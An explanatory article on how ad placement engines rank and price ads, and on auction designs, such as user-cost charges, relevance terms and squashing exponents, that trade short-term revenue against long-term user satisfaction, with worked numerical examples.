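# Short-term revenue and long-term user satisfaction in ad auctions and learned ranking

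## How an ad placement engine works and why it can wear out its audience

Most search engines and social networks are free to use and earn their money from advertising, and some app stores also sell ads in their search results. Whenever someone opens a page, software selects the ads, decides where to place each one and calculates what the advertiser will pay for a click. Search advertising revenue in the United States was $114.2 billion in 2025, according to industry figures cited in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026).

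The software learns mainly from records of which ads people clicked in the past, so it is good at getting clicks and money from each page. It can still do badly over a year, because users learn to skip the ads or take their searches elsewhere. Site operators have known this for a long time and have built corrections into their auctions. People still disagree about whether those corrections serve the long-run welfare of users and advertisers or the operator's own long-run revenue, two goals that only sometimes lead to the same choices.

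Much of what outsiders know about how such a system works internally comes from *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a paper written largely at Microsoft about ads on the search engine Bing.

### Users, advertisers and the publisher

Users come to a site for something other than its ads, such as the answer to a query, and they welcome an ad to the extent that it helps. Advertisers want customers who each cost less to win than they are worth. The publisher, which operates the site or app, provides the service that attracts users and sells advertisers a chance at their attention. *Internet Advertising* (Yuan, Abidin and colleagues, 2012) describes a loop in which users buy from advertisers, advertisers pay for space, and the publisher gives users information or a service instead of cash. An ad exchange or other middleman often stands between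 advertiser and publisher. Bottou and colleagues leave out the middlemen and consider a publisher big enough to run its own auctions, which is simpler and covers the largest sites.

An ad placement engine is the system a publisher uses to choose and price ads. Bottou and colleagues write that its purpose is to further the publisher's interests, but that "fortunately for everyone else" the publisher also has long-term interests, since its future revenue depends on users and advertisers staying satisfied. This gives users limited protection, because a publisher that cares about future revenue will avoid harms that would reduce it. But it has no such reason to avoid harms that users put up with because they don't notice them or have nowhere better to go.

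### One auction, step by step

Auctions of this kind are about as old as search advertising. According to Yuan and colleagues, the start-up Goto.com created paid search listings in 1998, Google began selling ads by second-price auction in February 2002 and started considering ad quality alongside bids that May, and Yahoo began considering ad quality in 2007.

An advertiser submits a bid in advance. It consists of the ad, a set of keywords, a rule for how closely a query has to match them, and the most the advertiser will pay for a click. When a user enters a query, the engine collects the eligible ads, which are those whose keywords match the query.

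For each eligible ad and each position on the page, a statistical model then estimates the click probability, the chance that this user will click this ad in that place. Multiplying the bid by the click probability gives the rank-score:

rank-score = bid × click probability

The rank-score is an amount of money per view. An advertiser who bids $2 a click and gets a click from one viewer in twenty is in effect offering ten cents each time the ad appears.

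The engine then chooses the layout. Bing at the time could put ads in the "mainline", directly above the search results, or in a sidebar. Users notice mainline ads more, which raises both the chance of a click on a relevant ad and the risk that an irrelevant one annoys them. The engine looks for the combination of positions and ads with the highest total rank-score, subject to rules such as allowing only one ad per advertiser and to a reserve, the minimum rank-score for each position. It can also show no ads. If the click probability is the product of a position factor and an ad factor, the engine can search quickly by keeping each advertiser's best ad, sorting these ads by bid times ad factor, and filling the positions from the top down.

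The engine sets the price last. In a generalized second-price auction, the winner pays the smallest bid that would have kept its position, and only if the user clicks.

Suppose that there is one position and that three ads compete for it.

| Ad | Bid per click | Click probability | Rank-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | 5% | 0.10 |
| B | $6 | 2% | 0.12 |
| C | $1 | 8% | 0.08 |

B wins. To stay ahead of A, it needs a score of 0.10, which takes a bid of $5 at a click probability of 2%, so B pays $5 a click. The publisher earns an average of $0.10 a view, which equals A's rank-score. With a single position, revenue per view always equals the runner-up's score unless the reserve is higher. A reserve of 0.11 would raise B's price to $5.50 a click, and a reserve of 0.13 would leave the position empty.

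B is also the ad that viewers are least likely to click. Its click rate is 2%, compared with 5% for A and 8% for C. B wins because each click is worth a lot to the advertiser. That isn't necessarily a problem, since a law firm, for example, may attract few clients but have a great deal to offer each of them. But the rank-score includes only the value of clicks. It assigns zero to the 98 viewers in 100 who don't click, whether they hardly noticed the ad or found it a nuisance.

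Under the second-price rule, an advertiser could not have had the same position for less by bidding lower, because the price is already the smallest bid that would have kept it. The best bid can still depend on what other advertisers do, because on a page with several positions, an advertiser may gain by bidding less and taking a lower, cheaper one. The standard analysis assumes that advertisers know everything relevant about one another, which Bottou and colleagues call a tempting assumption in a market that runs thousands of nearly identical auctions every second. If the assumption holds, the publisher only has to work out which reserve prices bring in the most money per auction.

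### Revenue per auction and revenue over time

Money per auction is the wrong target for a publisher that intends to stay in business, and a simple identity makes the difference visible:

revenue = sessions × ads shown per session × clicks per ad × price per click

A session is one visit, from the first query until the user stops interacting. Ad load, the second factor here, is the number of ads a user sees per page, session or hour, and the publisher can raise it overnight.

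If the page with the same three ads gains a second position that gets half as many clicks as the first, ad A fills it. Ad A has to beat C's score of 0.08, so it pays $1.60 a click. Its click probability in the lower position is 2.5%, so it adds $0.04 a view. The change takes an afternoon and raises revenue per page by 40%, from $0.10 to $0.14.

Losses may appear later in the other three factors. Users who find the page cluttered may come back less often, which lowers the number of sessions. Those who do come back may have learned to skip the ads, which lowers clicks per ad. If the remaining clicks lead to fewer sales, advertisers will bid less and the price per click will fall. In the example, these losses would have to reach a combined 29% before the publisher was worse off than with one ad. On the first day, the publisher can see only the short-run effect, before users have adapted. The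 long-run effect, once they have, may be smaller or have the opposite sign.

Rashid and Yoganarasimhan tested something close to this example on an Android app store with roughly 40 million monthly users. They split more than five million users into six groups and, for 66 days, showed one group the usual single ad above the search results and the others two, three, four, five or six. Revenue per user was 43% higher with six ads than with one. Users installed up to 5% fewer apps from search, counting both ads and ordinary results, and made up to 3% more searches, presumably because they had to look harder. Daily engagement (user activity on the site that can be logged immediately) fell by up to 2.2%, and it was trending downward among people who saw at least four ads per search.

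The extra ads appear to benefit the store, since revenue rose 43% and engagement fell only 2.2%. But the engagement loss was growing, so 66 days may be too short to know. Even if the loss had stopped at 2.2%, users would still be finding fewer of the apps they came for, and a store guided only by the revenue identity would have no reason to fix that. On searches where ads seldom led to an install, the additional ad positions harmed users without bringing in any additional revenue.

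A software bug at Bing produced a cruder version of the same effect. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that the bug gave users in an experiment very poor search results, yet queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more ads because the ads looked better beside bad results. Both measures were headline business goals at Bing, so a team that relied on them alone would have chosen to make the search engine worse.

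Kohavi and colleagues conclude that revenue per user should never decide an experiment by itself, and that the goal should be to increase sessions per user, since satisfied people come back. They compare the bug to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses its customers to competitors. The analogy is good, though it depends on users having a competitor to switch to.

### How the audience wears out

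Bottou and colleagues name several ways in which an engine that maximises revenue per auction can lose the user goodwill it depends on. The most obvious is showing too many irrelevant ads, which trains users to ignore ads altogether and may drive them to competing sites. A lasting drop in users' willingness to look at or click ads is called ads blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured it on Google's search pages in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

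Ads blindness spreads to advertisers who did not cause it. After seeing twenty useless ads, a user stops looking at that part of the page, and the next advertiser loses the click, even if it sells exactly what the user wants.

Because the rank-score multiplies an ad's bid by its click probability, a high enough bid can also make up for any lack of relevance. Bottou and colleagues note that advertisers can artificially lift irrelevant ads by raising their bids for a time. If a fourth ad, D, enters the one-position auction with a click probability of 0.5% and a bid of $30, its score is 0.15, so it beats B and pays $24 a click. The auction has improved by the measure of revenue, since the publisher now earns $0.12 a view instead of $0.10, but 199 out of 200 viewers get an ad they have no use for.

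Some advertisers on Bing bid extreme amounts to capture every available opening, hoping the second-price rule will keep the price they pay reasonable. Bottou and colleagues suspect these advertisers underestimate the risk of an occasional very expensive click.

A deceptive ad raises its score through click probability rather than its bid. By promising something it does not have, it can draw a lot of clicks and send people to a spam site. Suppose ad E bids only $1 but one viewer in five clicks it. Its score is 0.20, which beats B's 0.12, and it pays 60 cents a click where B would have paid $5. The more people the ad deceives into clicking, the higher it ranks and the less it pays per click. Giving click probability more weight in the score alone would not fix this, because it would push D down the page but E further up.

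The publisher has to deal with these problems because hardly anyone else will. In the experience of Bottou and colleagues, continued user satisfaction matters more to the publisher than to the advertisers. An advertiser has less reason to protect it because the advertiser keeps the whole benefit of a click won by annoying or misleading people, while the publisher and the site's other advertisers bear most of the harm.

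### Why click data leave the damage out

An ad placement engine that learns only from clicks will not detect on its own that it is wearing out its audience, however good it gets.

A click model learns from records of past ad views, each marked with whether the user clicked. An ad that a user overlooked and an ad that made the user angry are recorded the same way, because neither got a click. A click on a deceptive ad counts as a success. If a week of bad ads leaves someone less inclined to click, the drop appears in the next week's records, next to other ads, and the model lowers its estimates for those ads. A user who has left for good adds no more records. Even if a model predicted every click perfectly, the engine would still choose ads that wear users out, because the model predicts only clicks on the current page and the damage happens on later pages.

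Even on a single page, the estimates can miss how ads affect each other. The basic Bing model scored each ad in each position without regard to its neighbours, but a strong top ad apparently takes clicks from the one below it. Bottou and colleagues compared 4,000 pages that had at least two mainline ads, separating pages where the model expected the second ad to do well from pages where it did not. In both groups, the second ad was clicked less often below a popular top ad: on 15.6% of pages against 18.1% in one group, and 4.8% against 5.1% in the other. With the groups combined, it was clicked more often below a popular top ad, on 7.5% of pages against 6.2%, probably because shoppers click more on everything. Bottou and colleagues warn that some factor they had not thought of could reverse the result again.

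Larger models do not solve this problem. Meta (2026) describes an Instagram ad-ranking system built at the scale of large language models, with room for about a trillion parameters. It reports that since late 2025 the system has increased ad conversions by 3% and click-through rate by 5% among the users it targeted. A conversion is a purchase or other action the advertiser wanted, so it is better evidence of a useful ad than a click. But both figures measure how people responded to the ads they were shown, so we can't tell from them whether those people will be as willing to look at ads next year.

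Bottou and colleagues considered modelling the whole chain from the ads a person sees today to what that person does next month. They found it fairly easy to model all the auctions in one user's thirty-minute session, but practically impossible to do so over several weeks. Bing served thousands of pages a second, and each slightly changed the satisfaction of one user and a few advertisers. The combined effect became measurable only after weeks. The Bing team therefore used substitute measures. Human judges rated how relevant the ads were, and the team used auction data to estimate how much value advertisers kept after paying. In one exercise, the team tuned the auction to maximise the estimated value of the clicks to advertisers instead of the publisher's revenue, while capping the average number of mainline ads. They reasoned that an increase in this total value was less likely than an increase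 in revenue to come from raising prices, and that the cap would protect users. However, a cap on the number of ads treats useful and useless ads alike.

Feeds have the same problem, since ads and posts share one column and an off-putting ad can end the visit immediately. *Ad-load Balancing via Off-policy Learning in a Content Marketplace* (2023) reports that going from no ads to two in a batch of posts raised ad clicks and short-term revenue but lowered user satisfaction, and that people were more likely to abandon the feed just after the fixed positions where ads appeared. Unpaid posts can cause the same problem. Machine-learning models also select and rank these posts, as Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* explains for Facebook, and ranking them by predicted clicks, replies or viewing time can favour posts that people react to but later wish they had not seen.

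### Relevance terms and bid discounts

Bottou and colleagues report that Bing changed its auction from the textbook form in two ways, and they give a separate reason for each.

One approach was to add terms to the rank-score that measure user satisfaction or the relevance of the ad. Bid times click probability leaves out an ad's effect on users, so the publisher adds an estimate of it. If the publisher judges B a poor match for the query and takes 0.03 off its score, B drops to 0.09 and A wins with 0.10. A now has to beat 0.09, so it pays $1.80 a click and the publisher earns $0.09 a view. In return, five viewers in a hundred find something worth clicking, up from two. The publisher gives up a cent a view, a tenth of its revenue on that page, and expects to get it back from users who keep looking at ads. The example assumes a size for the deduction, but choosing the right size is the hard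 part.

Ad platforms now routinely include relevance in their ranking scores. Instagram ranks ads by a "total value score" that combines the advertiser's bid, an estimated action rate and an ad quality score. Google's *About Ad Rank*, a help page for advertisers, lists the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to alongside the bid, and describes minimum scores for appearing at all and for appearing at the top. In its simplified example, seven ads score 80, 50, 30, 10, −10, −30 and −35. The minimum is 40 for the top of the page and 0 for anywhere on it, so two ads go above the search results, two go lower down and three do not appear. A bid multiplied by a probability can never be negative, so the scores in this example must include something besides expected payment. Google also tells advertisers that better ads often pay less per click, which gives them a reason to improve the ad before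 they raise the bid.

The other change at Bing was the bid discount, which automatically reduces a bid where a click is likely to be worth less than the bid assumes. The discount is useful because advertisers know less than they are assumed to know. An advertiser sets one bid for many different searches and cannot tell in advance what a click from each will bring. The very high bidders are an extreme case, since they do not know what they are agreeing to pay. If clicks on B from one kind of search lead to half the usual number of sales, the engine can treat B's $6 bid there as $3. B's score then falls to 0.06, A wins at $1.60 a click, and B's owner avoids paying for clicks that would have cost more than they were worth.

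In both cases the user sees ad A and the publisher earns less on the page than it could have. But the deduction from B's score depended on an estimate of B's effect on users, while the discount depended on an estimate of what B's clicks are worth to its advertiser. These estimates will often conflict, because an ad can annoy almost everyone who sees it and still make its advertiser a lot of money. At Bing, additional statistical models produced both estimates, and the publisher decided what those models should learn to predict.

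## Theory: charging advertisers for harm to the user's experience

The 0.03 deducted from B's score was an assumed figure, but a publisher could in principle calculate it by estimating how much revenue it will lose later because people saw or clicked the ad. *Ad auction design and user experience* (Abrams and Schwarz, 2007) proposed charging the advertiser that amount. Most later work builds on that paper, and Deng, Mao and colleagues, in *Autobidding Auctions in the Presence of User Costs* (2023), know of no earlier one on auctions with user costs.

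### Subtracting the cost and adding it back

The engine subtracts the user cost of a click on each ad from the advertiser's bid and ranks the ads by what is left. The winner pays the price set by this adjusted auction plus the user cost of its own ad.

Suppose each click on B costs the publisher $1.50 in future revenue, because some of the people who click are disappointed and click fewer ads afterwards. Clicks on A and C have no such cost. B's $6 bid then counts as $4.50, which takes the same 0.03 off its score, so A wins again at $1.80 a click and the publisher earns $0.09 a view. Showing B would have earned the publisher $0.10 a view, one cent more, but lost it an expected $0.03 later (2% of $1.50).

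With a smaller user cost, B would keep its place but pay more. At 50 cents a click, B's score is 0.11, which still beats A. B pays the adjusted auction's price of $5 plus the 50 cents, or $5.50 a click. The publisher collects an extra cent per view, which is what it expects to lose later.

Although B has already lost ground in the ranking, the engine must also add the cost back to B's price, or the deduction would achieve nothing. B's owner could respond to a $1.50 deduction by bidding $7.50, which restores the score of 0.12, and would still pay only $5 for a click worth $6. If the engine adds the cost back, the same bid leads to a price of $6.50, which is more than the click is worth, so B's owner does better to let A win. Adding the cost back also follows the usual second-price rule, under which B pays the smallest bid that keeps it in first place. Taking $1.50 off B's bid raises that minimum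 by $1.50.

Economists call this a Pigovian tax, after Arthur Pigou. A factory that pays nothing for its smoke will produce too much of it. If it has to pay for the damage, it will produce only where the output is worth more than the damage. Likewise, the publisher does not ban B, which can return if its owner values a click at more than $6.50. But a government taxing smoke is supposed to count the damage to everyone who breathes it, whereas the publisher counts only the damage to itself and keeps the money.

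According to Deng and colleagues, Abrams and Schwarz proved that when advertisers try to maximize their profit from each auction, the rule has an equilibrium with the highest possible total of advertiser value minus user cost, even with several positions on the page. In the example, this total rises from $0.09 to $0.10 a view. The rule doesn't guarantee advertisers any of that gain, and here the winning advertiser's profit falls from $0.02 to $0.01, while the publisher's share, net of later losses, rises from $0.07 to $0.09.

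### When annoying ads are the effective ones

Advertisers can take their money elsewhere, so a publisher has to care how the gain is split. *Incorporating Hidden Costs of Annoying Ads in Display Auctions* (Stourm and Bax, 2017) studies this for display ads, such as banners, which appear beside or within a page's content. It considers a single ad slot for which advertisers bid per view instead of per click, so the ranking doesn't depend on click probability.

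They worry that advertisers may pay more to show annoying ads because these ads are hard to ignore. They cite a study of Yahoo's mobile news stream in which the quarter of ads with the highest click rates also had the largest share of highly offensive ads.

In the first example, everyone gains. Ten advertisers compete, with randomly drawn values and user costs. In a plain second-price auction, the advertiser with the highest value wins, even though its ad harms users considerably. When advertisers are charged for user costs, the winner ranks only sixth by value, but its user cost is negative because viewers slightly like its ad.

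| | Plain second-price auction | With the user-cost charge |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the slot to the winner | 6.04 | 4.50 |
| Price the winner pays | 5.57 | 3.75 |
| Publisher's later loss | 2.20 | −0.09 |
| Publisher's revenue after later effects | 3.37 | 3.84 |
| Winner's profit | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The publisher's immediate revenue falls by a third. A team that judged the change on its first week would throw it out.

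The advertiser's gain is less obvious. A winner's profit is the gap between the top two bids, or the top two adjusted bids if there is a charge. Because some ads are much more annoying than others, subtracting the costs spreads the bids out and tends to widen the gap at the top. But this depends on how Stourm and Bax generated the data. They set each ad's cost to a quarter of its value plus a random amount large enough to outweigh the part based on value, so annoyance and value were only loosely linked.

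The result is very different if value and user cost are perfectly linked. Suppose two advertisers have values of $6 and $5, and each ad's user cost is exactly a quarter of its value. The first advertiser wins with or without the charge, so viewers see the same ad. Without the charge, it pays $5 and profits by $1. With the charge, the adjusted bids are $4.50 and $3.75, so it pays $3.75 plus its own user cost of $1.50, or $5.25, and profits by 75 cents. The charge moves 25 cents from the winning advertiser to the publisher and changes nothing for viewers or the losing advertiser.

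Most markets presumably lie somewhere in between. Stourm and Bax prove that advertisers as a group gain if the costs spread out the highest bids and enough advertisers compete. If values and costs follow normal distributions, about three advertisers are enough when the average ad's value equals its cost. When the average ad falls one standard deviation short of covering its cost, about 12 are needed, and at two standard deviations, about 90. In a sample they cite of some 83,500 auctions on Microsoft's ad exchange, the median number of bidders was 6 and the maximum was 15. So the charge seems unlikely to hurt advertisers on a slot with many bidders and mostly tolerable ads. Advertisers would probably lose on a slot where most ads do more harm than they are worth, which is also where viewers have the most to gain.

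The publisher gains on average in both cases, as long as at least two advertisers can cover their user costs. It can lose in the opposite situation, where the most valuable ads are also the most pleasant, because the charge makes it lower the price of those ads in return for goodwill it used to get for free.

Stourm and Bax show that the charge never replaces an ad with one that has a higher user cost. The new winner's value is no higher than the old winner's, so it can win on value minus cost only if its cost is lower.

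The effect should grow as advertisers adapt. An advertiser with several versions of an ad will enter the most valuable one in a plain auction, but under the charge it will enter the one worth most after the charge is deducted. That gives it much more reason than an outright ban would to develop ads that work without irritating users. Meta's *low quality or disruptive experiences* policy, for example, bans sensationalised headlines that mislead people and links to pages filled mostly with unrelated or low-quality ads. Stourm and Bax argue that where annoying ads are profitable, advertisers will go to the limit of what a ban allows. However, a ban requires only a yes-or-no decision about each ad, while a charge requires a figure for the ad's harm to users, which Stourm and Bax assume the publisher and the advertiser both know.

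### Charges per view and per click

An ad can do its harm at different moments. A garish banner annoys everyone who sees it, while a misleading one annoys the people who click. Bax (2019), in *Collecting Charges for Ad Impact on User Experience for Different Price Types*, notes that Abrams and Schwarz dealt with harm per click for advertisers who pay per click, and works out the other combinations. For an advertiser who pays per click, with both kinds of harm, the formulas are:

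adjusted rank-score = (bid − cost per click) × click probability − cost per view

price of a click = auction price + cost per click + (cost per view ÷ click probability)

The last term is needed because this advertiser pays only when someone clicks. If each view of an ad does 3 cents of damage and one viewer in fifty clicks, the price of each click has to include $1.50 for the damage from fifty views.

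Each of the two charges deals with one of the troublesome ads from the earlier auction. Ad D bids $30 and gets a click from one viewer in 200, for a score of 0.15. A user cost of $1.50 a click, enough to remove B, would lower D's score by less than 0.01, because hardly anyone clicks it. But if showing D to people with no use for it costs 6 cents a view, its score falls to 0.09 and it loses. The deceptive ad E bids $1 and gets a click from one viewer in five, for a score of 0.20. A cost of one cent a view barely changes E's score, but a cost of 60 cents a click lowers it to 0.08.

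For an advertiser who pays per view, the engine instead multiplies the cost per click by the click probability and adds the result to the price of each view. Bax's general rule is that a publisher can shift a charge from one event to another as long as the expected total stays the same. If the expected harm is greater than the advertiser's whole offer, the ad should not enter the auction.

These conversions are only as accurate as the predicted click rate. If an ad does 3 cents of damage per view and the engine predicts a 2% click rate, the engine charges $1.50 a click. If the real rate is 1%, it collects 1.5 cents per view, half of what it should.

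### Where the cost could come from

So far the user cost has been a given number. *User Response in Ad Auctions* (Cai, Feng and colleagues, 2024) derives it from a model of how users change.

In the model, a single number between 0 and 1 represents the user's readiness to click. The engine runs an auction and shows one or more ads, and the user's readiness then rises or falls by an amount that depends on which ads appeared. The next auction starts from the new level. This is a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each choice affects the situation in which the next is made, and what happens next depends only on the present situation and choice. The publisher wants to maximize total revenue over an endless series of auctions, with later revenue discounted by a factor γ (below 1) for each round.

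The result uses a standard idea from auction theory, the virtual value. A seller who does not know what an advertiser would pay cannot collect the full amount. The virtual value is the advertiser's value minus an allowance for this shortfall, and the auction that earns the most in a single round picks the advertiser with the highest virtual value. If an advertiser's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1, the virtual value is twice the value minus $1. An advertiser with a value of 80 cents has a virtual value of 60 cents. An advertiser with a value below 50 cents has a negative virtual value, so a seller interested in only one round turns it away.

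Cai and colleagues prove that the best long-run auction keeps this form and adds one term. At each round the engine should show the set of ads that maximises

readiness to click × sum of virtual values + γ × (expected future revenue after these ads − expected future revenue after no ads)

and show nothing if no set gives a positive total. The theorem assumes that the positions are identical and that an advertiser's virtual value never falls as its value rises.

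The added term is a user cost with the sign reversed. For a user whose readiness is 10%, an ad with a virtual value of 60 cents is worth 6 cents now. If it reduces the publisher's future revenue by 5 cents, its total value is 1 cent. A second ad with a virtual value of 20 cents is worth only 2 cents now, but if it adds 1 cent to future revenue, its total is 3 cents and it wins. Even an ad with a negative virtual value can be worth showing if it makes the user more ready to click. Abrams and Schwarz's subtraction is therefore the right kind of correction for a publisher that counts future revenue, but the amount depends on the user as well as the ad.

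Cai and colleagues give an example of how much the user's state can matter. A user's readiness is 0, ½ or 1. One advertiser has a good ad but will pay almost nothing, and the other has a bad ad and will pay $1. The good ad brings readiness to 1. The bad ad lowers it from 1 to ½ or from ½ to 0, and a user who reaches 0 never clicks again. The best policy alternates between the ads, showing the bad ad when readiness is 1 and then the good ad to restore it. This earns about 50 cents a round. A fixed auction that ignores the user's state earns almost nothing in the long run.

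Because the optimal auction is complicated, Cai and colleagues also study a simpler one, closer to what publishers already run. Each advertiser must meet a personal reserve, and the highest remaining bidder pays the greater of its own reserve and the next bid. For one ad slot and ads that are either good or bad for the user's experience, they prove that a two-stage version earns at least an eighth of the optimal long-run revenue. It shows good and bad ads with the same probabilities as the optimal auction, so the user's readiness follows the same path. One of the two groups of ads brings in at least half of the optimal revenue, and the simpler auction secures at least a quarter of that group's share. With many ads of each kind, the overall guarantee approaches a quarter. These are worst cases, and Cai and colleagues suspect the true figure is closer to a half, but a publisher would not accept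 an eighth of its revenue in exchange for a simpler auction.

Cai and colleagues also assume that advertisers consider only the current auction, arguing that an advertiser doesn't know who the user is and may never reach the same one twice. This assumption seems reasonable for a plumber who buys search ads, but less so for a large retailer that advertises to the same shoppers every day.

The stronger assumption is that the publisher knows, or can learn, how each ad changes the user. Cai and colleagues show that the publisher can learn a nearly optimal policy from samples, but only if it can show any set of ads to a user in any state and observe what happens. The number of trials their proof requires also grows with the sixth power of 1/(1 − γ). If the publisher discounts revenue by 1% a round, that factor alone is a trillion. Far fewer trials would probably be enough in practice, but Bottou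 and colleagues found it practically impossible to model users' responses over several weeks, even with all of Bing's traffic.

### Automated bidders that do not mind paying

A tax on pollution works because the polluter would rather keep the money. Many advertisers now leave bidding to software with a different objective. It buys as much value as it can, such as clicks or sales, while keeping the overall return at or above a target the advertiser sets. Deng and colleagues, most of them at Google, cite an estimate that over 90% of online advertising went through automated tools of some kind in 2022.

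Such a bidder needs its purchases to be worth their price only in total, so it can use what it saves on some to overpay for others.

One case from their proof, with round numbers, shows how the total benefit can fall. An advertiser has two openings to show an ad and no rivals. The first is worth 10 cents to it and does users 90 cents of harm. The second is worth $11 and does $10 of harm. Under the usual charge, the advertiser can have each opening by paying for the harm. An advertiser seeking profit buys only the second, so the total benefit, after subtracting the harm, is $1. If the software buys instead, its rule is that total value must at least equal total spending. The second opening leaves it $1 to spare, and it spends 90 cents of that on the first. It has then paid $10.90 for $11.10 of value, which meets its target but reduces the total benefit to 20 cents.

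The software does this by multiplying all its values by the same factor, here nine, before it bids. The user cost stays the same while the bids grow, so deducting it barely affects the ranking. Deng and colleagues prove that in the worst case almost all of the possible benefit disappears.

They propose multiplying the user costs too. If the publisher in the example charged 1.1 times the harm, the second opening would cost $11, leaving nothing for the first. But advertisers need different multipliers, and a single one for the whole market can still fail almost completely. Deng and colleagues guarantee at least half of the best possible benefit with a suitable multiplier for each auction, and at least a quarter with one for each bidder.

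To calculate these multipliers, a publisher would need to know what each opening is worth to each advertiser, which advertisers normally keep private. Deng and colleagues say their designs are demonstrations, not meant for practical use. In their simulations on partly artificial data derived from a large search engine's auctions, multipliers set per auction closed 14% of the gap between the ordinary charge and the ideal result, and those set per bidder closed 9%. Two variants based on how strongly advertisers competed closed 29% and 20%, but they have no proven guarantee.

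### What Google and Meta publish

Google and Meta both describe auctions with a place for something like a user cost, but neither publishes the arithmetic.

For search ads, Google lists six factors: the bid, ad quality, the minimum scores, the competition, the context of the search, and the expected effect of extras such as a phone number. Quality covers how useful and relevant the ad is, whether the page matches what the ad led people to expect, and how easy the page is to use. It therefore includes some harm that a click model would miss or even reward, as with ad E. Quality also helps to set the minimum score, so a poor ad can face a higher minimum as well as a lower ranking. For ads on other sites, Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* mentions only bids, campaign goals and a quality score.

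Instagram's ad quality score uses feedback from people who view or hide the ad, along with signs of low quality such as sensationalised language, too much text in the image, or "engagement bait" (posts that beg for likes or comments). A user who hides an ad gives the publisher information that a missing click does not, without leaving the site.

This broadly matches the theory. An ad that users dislike ranks lower at the same bid, and Google says that advertisers with better ads often pay less per click, as they would if the winner had to pay for its ad's harm to users. But Google's pricing differs from a second-price auction, where the price doesn't depend on the size of the winner's lead. On Google, an advertiser whose ad scores far above its rival's may pay more in return for greater certainty of winning.

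In theory, the correction should also equal the expected loss, dollar for dollar. Neither company says what units its quality score is in or how it chooses the weight. A publisher could set the weight to match its future losses, to match the harm to users, or to maximize this quarter's revenue, and its public description would be the same in all three cases.

### Harm that costs the publisher nothing

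Stourm and Bax, like Cai and colleagues, treat the cost of an annoying ad as the revenue the publisher loses because of it. This cost is zero if users are worse off but keep visiting and clicking as before.

In the three-ad auction, suppose each click on B does users $3 of harm, by their own estimate, through wasted time and a bad purchase. Most of them have no good alternative to the site, so the publisher later loses only 50 cents per click. If it charges B 50 cents for the harm, B still wins at $5.50 a click, and the publisher makes $0.10 a view after the later loss. If it charged the full $3, B's score would drop to 0.06 and A would win. A would have to beat only C's score of 0.08, so the publisher would make $0.08 a view. Counting the full harm, A is worth $0.10 a view and B only $0.06, but the publisher would have to give up a fifth of its revenue to show A.

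The charge therefore depends on how easily users can leave. Two publishers could show the same ad and harm their users equally, but the one with less competition would charge the advertiser less. Stourm and Bax suggest that large publishers, which attract enough bidders to make the charge work, might adopt it first and increase their lead over smaller ones. If their lead grew, their users would have fewer alternatives, and the loss that the charge is based on would shrink.

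Lost revenue can also overstate harm to users. A search ad that finds someone a reliable plumber may end that person's searches for plumbers for years. The publisher then loses revenue because the ad was good, and a literal version of the rule would charge the advertiser for that loss. In the Bing bug, by contrast, worse search results raised queries and revenue, so an estimate made over those few days would have treated the harm as a benefit.

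Perfect measurement would not remove the conflict between revenue and user satisfaction. In Cai and colleagues' example, the publisher knows exactly how the bad ad affects the user, and its best policy is still to show that ad every other time. It shows the good ad in between to restore the user's willingness to click, which the next bad ad uses up again.

A publisher that sets the reserve for revenue similarly has no particular reason to choose the level that is best for users. A presentation published by the American Antitrust Institute (2018) sketches how users fare as a search engine raises its reserve. At first they gain, because ordinary search results replace weak ads. Beyond some point they lose, because the ads removed were better than the results that replace them. Advertisers' interests, meanwhile, conflict with the publisher's medium-term revenue.

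The alternative is to include the user's own gain or loss in the auction. Engel and Chickering (2008), in *Incorporating User Utility Into Sponsored-Search Auctions*, observed that most analyses ranked ads either by bid alone or by bid times click rate, neither of which has a term for what the user gets. Deng and colleagues count harm to the user against the total benefit, whether or not the publisher loses any money. Their formula for the deduction is the same as Abrams and Schwarz's, but they assume that the auction can observe the harm directly and that the seller wants to maximise the total benefit instead of its own revenue.

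## Simulations and logged auctions: how heavily to weight predicted clicks

To charge advertisers for harm, a publisher needs a dollar figure for each ad's effect on users, and publishers have seldom had one. They do have a click probability for every ad, so a simpler correction is to change how much that probability counts. The engine raises it to a power, α, before multiplying by the bid:

rank-score = bid × (click probability)^α

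Researchers call α the squashing exponent. Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary rank-score. Setting α = 0 removes the click probability, so the engine ranks by bid alone, as the first search ad auctions did. An exponent between 0 and 1 reduces the differences between popular and unpopular ads, and one above 1 increases them. The winner still pays the smallest bid that would have kept its position.

With the three ads from the earlier example (A bids $2 and gets clicks from 5% of viewers, B bids $6 at 2%, C bids $1 at 8%), the exponent has these effects:

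| α | Winner | Price per click | Revenue per view | Viewers who click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | $2.00 | $0.040 | 2% |
| 0.5 | B | $3.16 | $0.063 | 2% |
| 1 | B | $5.00 | $0.100 | 2% |
| 1.5 | C | $0.99 | $0.079 | 8% |

Raising the weight on predicted clicks from 1 to 1.5 costs the publisher about a fifth of its revenue, and four times as many people click the ad shown.

The table holds the bids fixed, but real advertisers would change theirs, because α changes the price of moving up a place on a page with several positions. Anyone choosing an exponent therefore has to predict how advertisers will respond.

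A higher exponent isn't always better for users, either. The deceptive ad E, which bids $1 and tricks one viewer in five into clicking, wins at α = 1 and pays 60 cents a click. Raising α to 1.5 would cut that price to 25 cents, while lowering it to 0.5 would make E lose to B.

### Handicapping the popular ad

In the table, the publisher loses money by lowering α below 1 because B, the high bidder, is also the ad that people click least. A lower α widens B's lead, so B pays less. If an ad leads because people click it more, a lower α narrows its lead and raises its price.

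Suppose that advertiser F bids $2 and one viewer in ten clicks its ad, while advertiser G bids $2.50 and one viewer in 25 clicks. At α = 1, F wins by 0.20 to 0.10 and pays $1 a click, so the publisher earns 10 cents a view. At α = 0.5, F still wins, but G is much closer behind, so F pays $1.58 a click. Revenue rises to almost 16 cents a view. Users see the same ad, and F pays the extra money. At α = 0, G wins the position and revenue drops to 8 cents a view. Revenue is highest when the exponent brings G as close as possible to F without letting G win.

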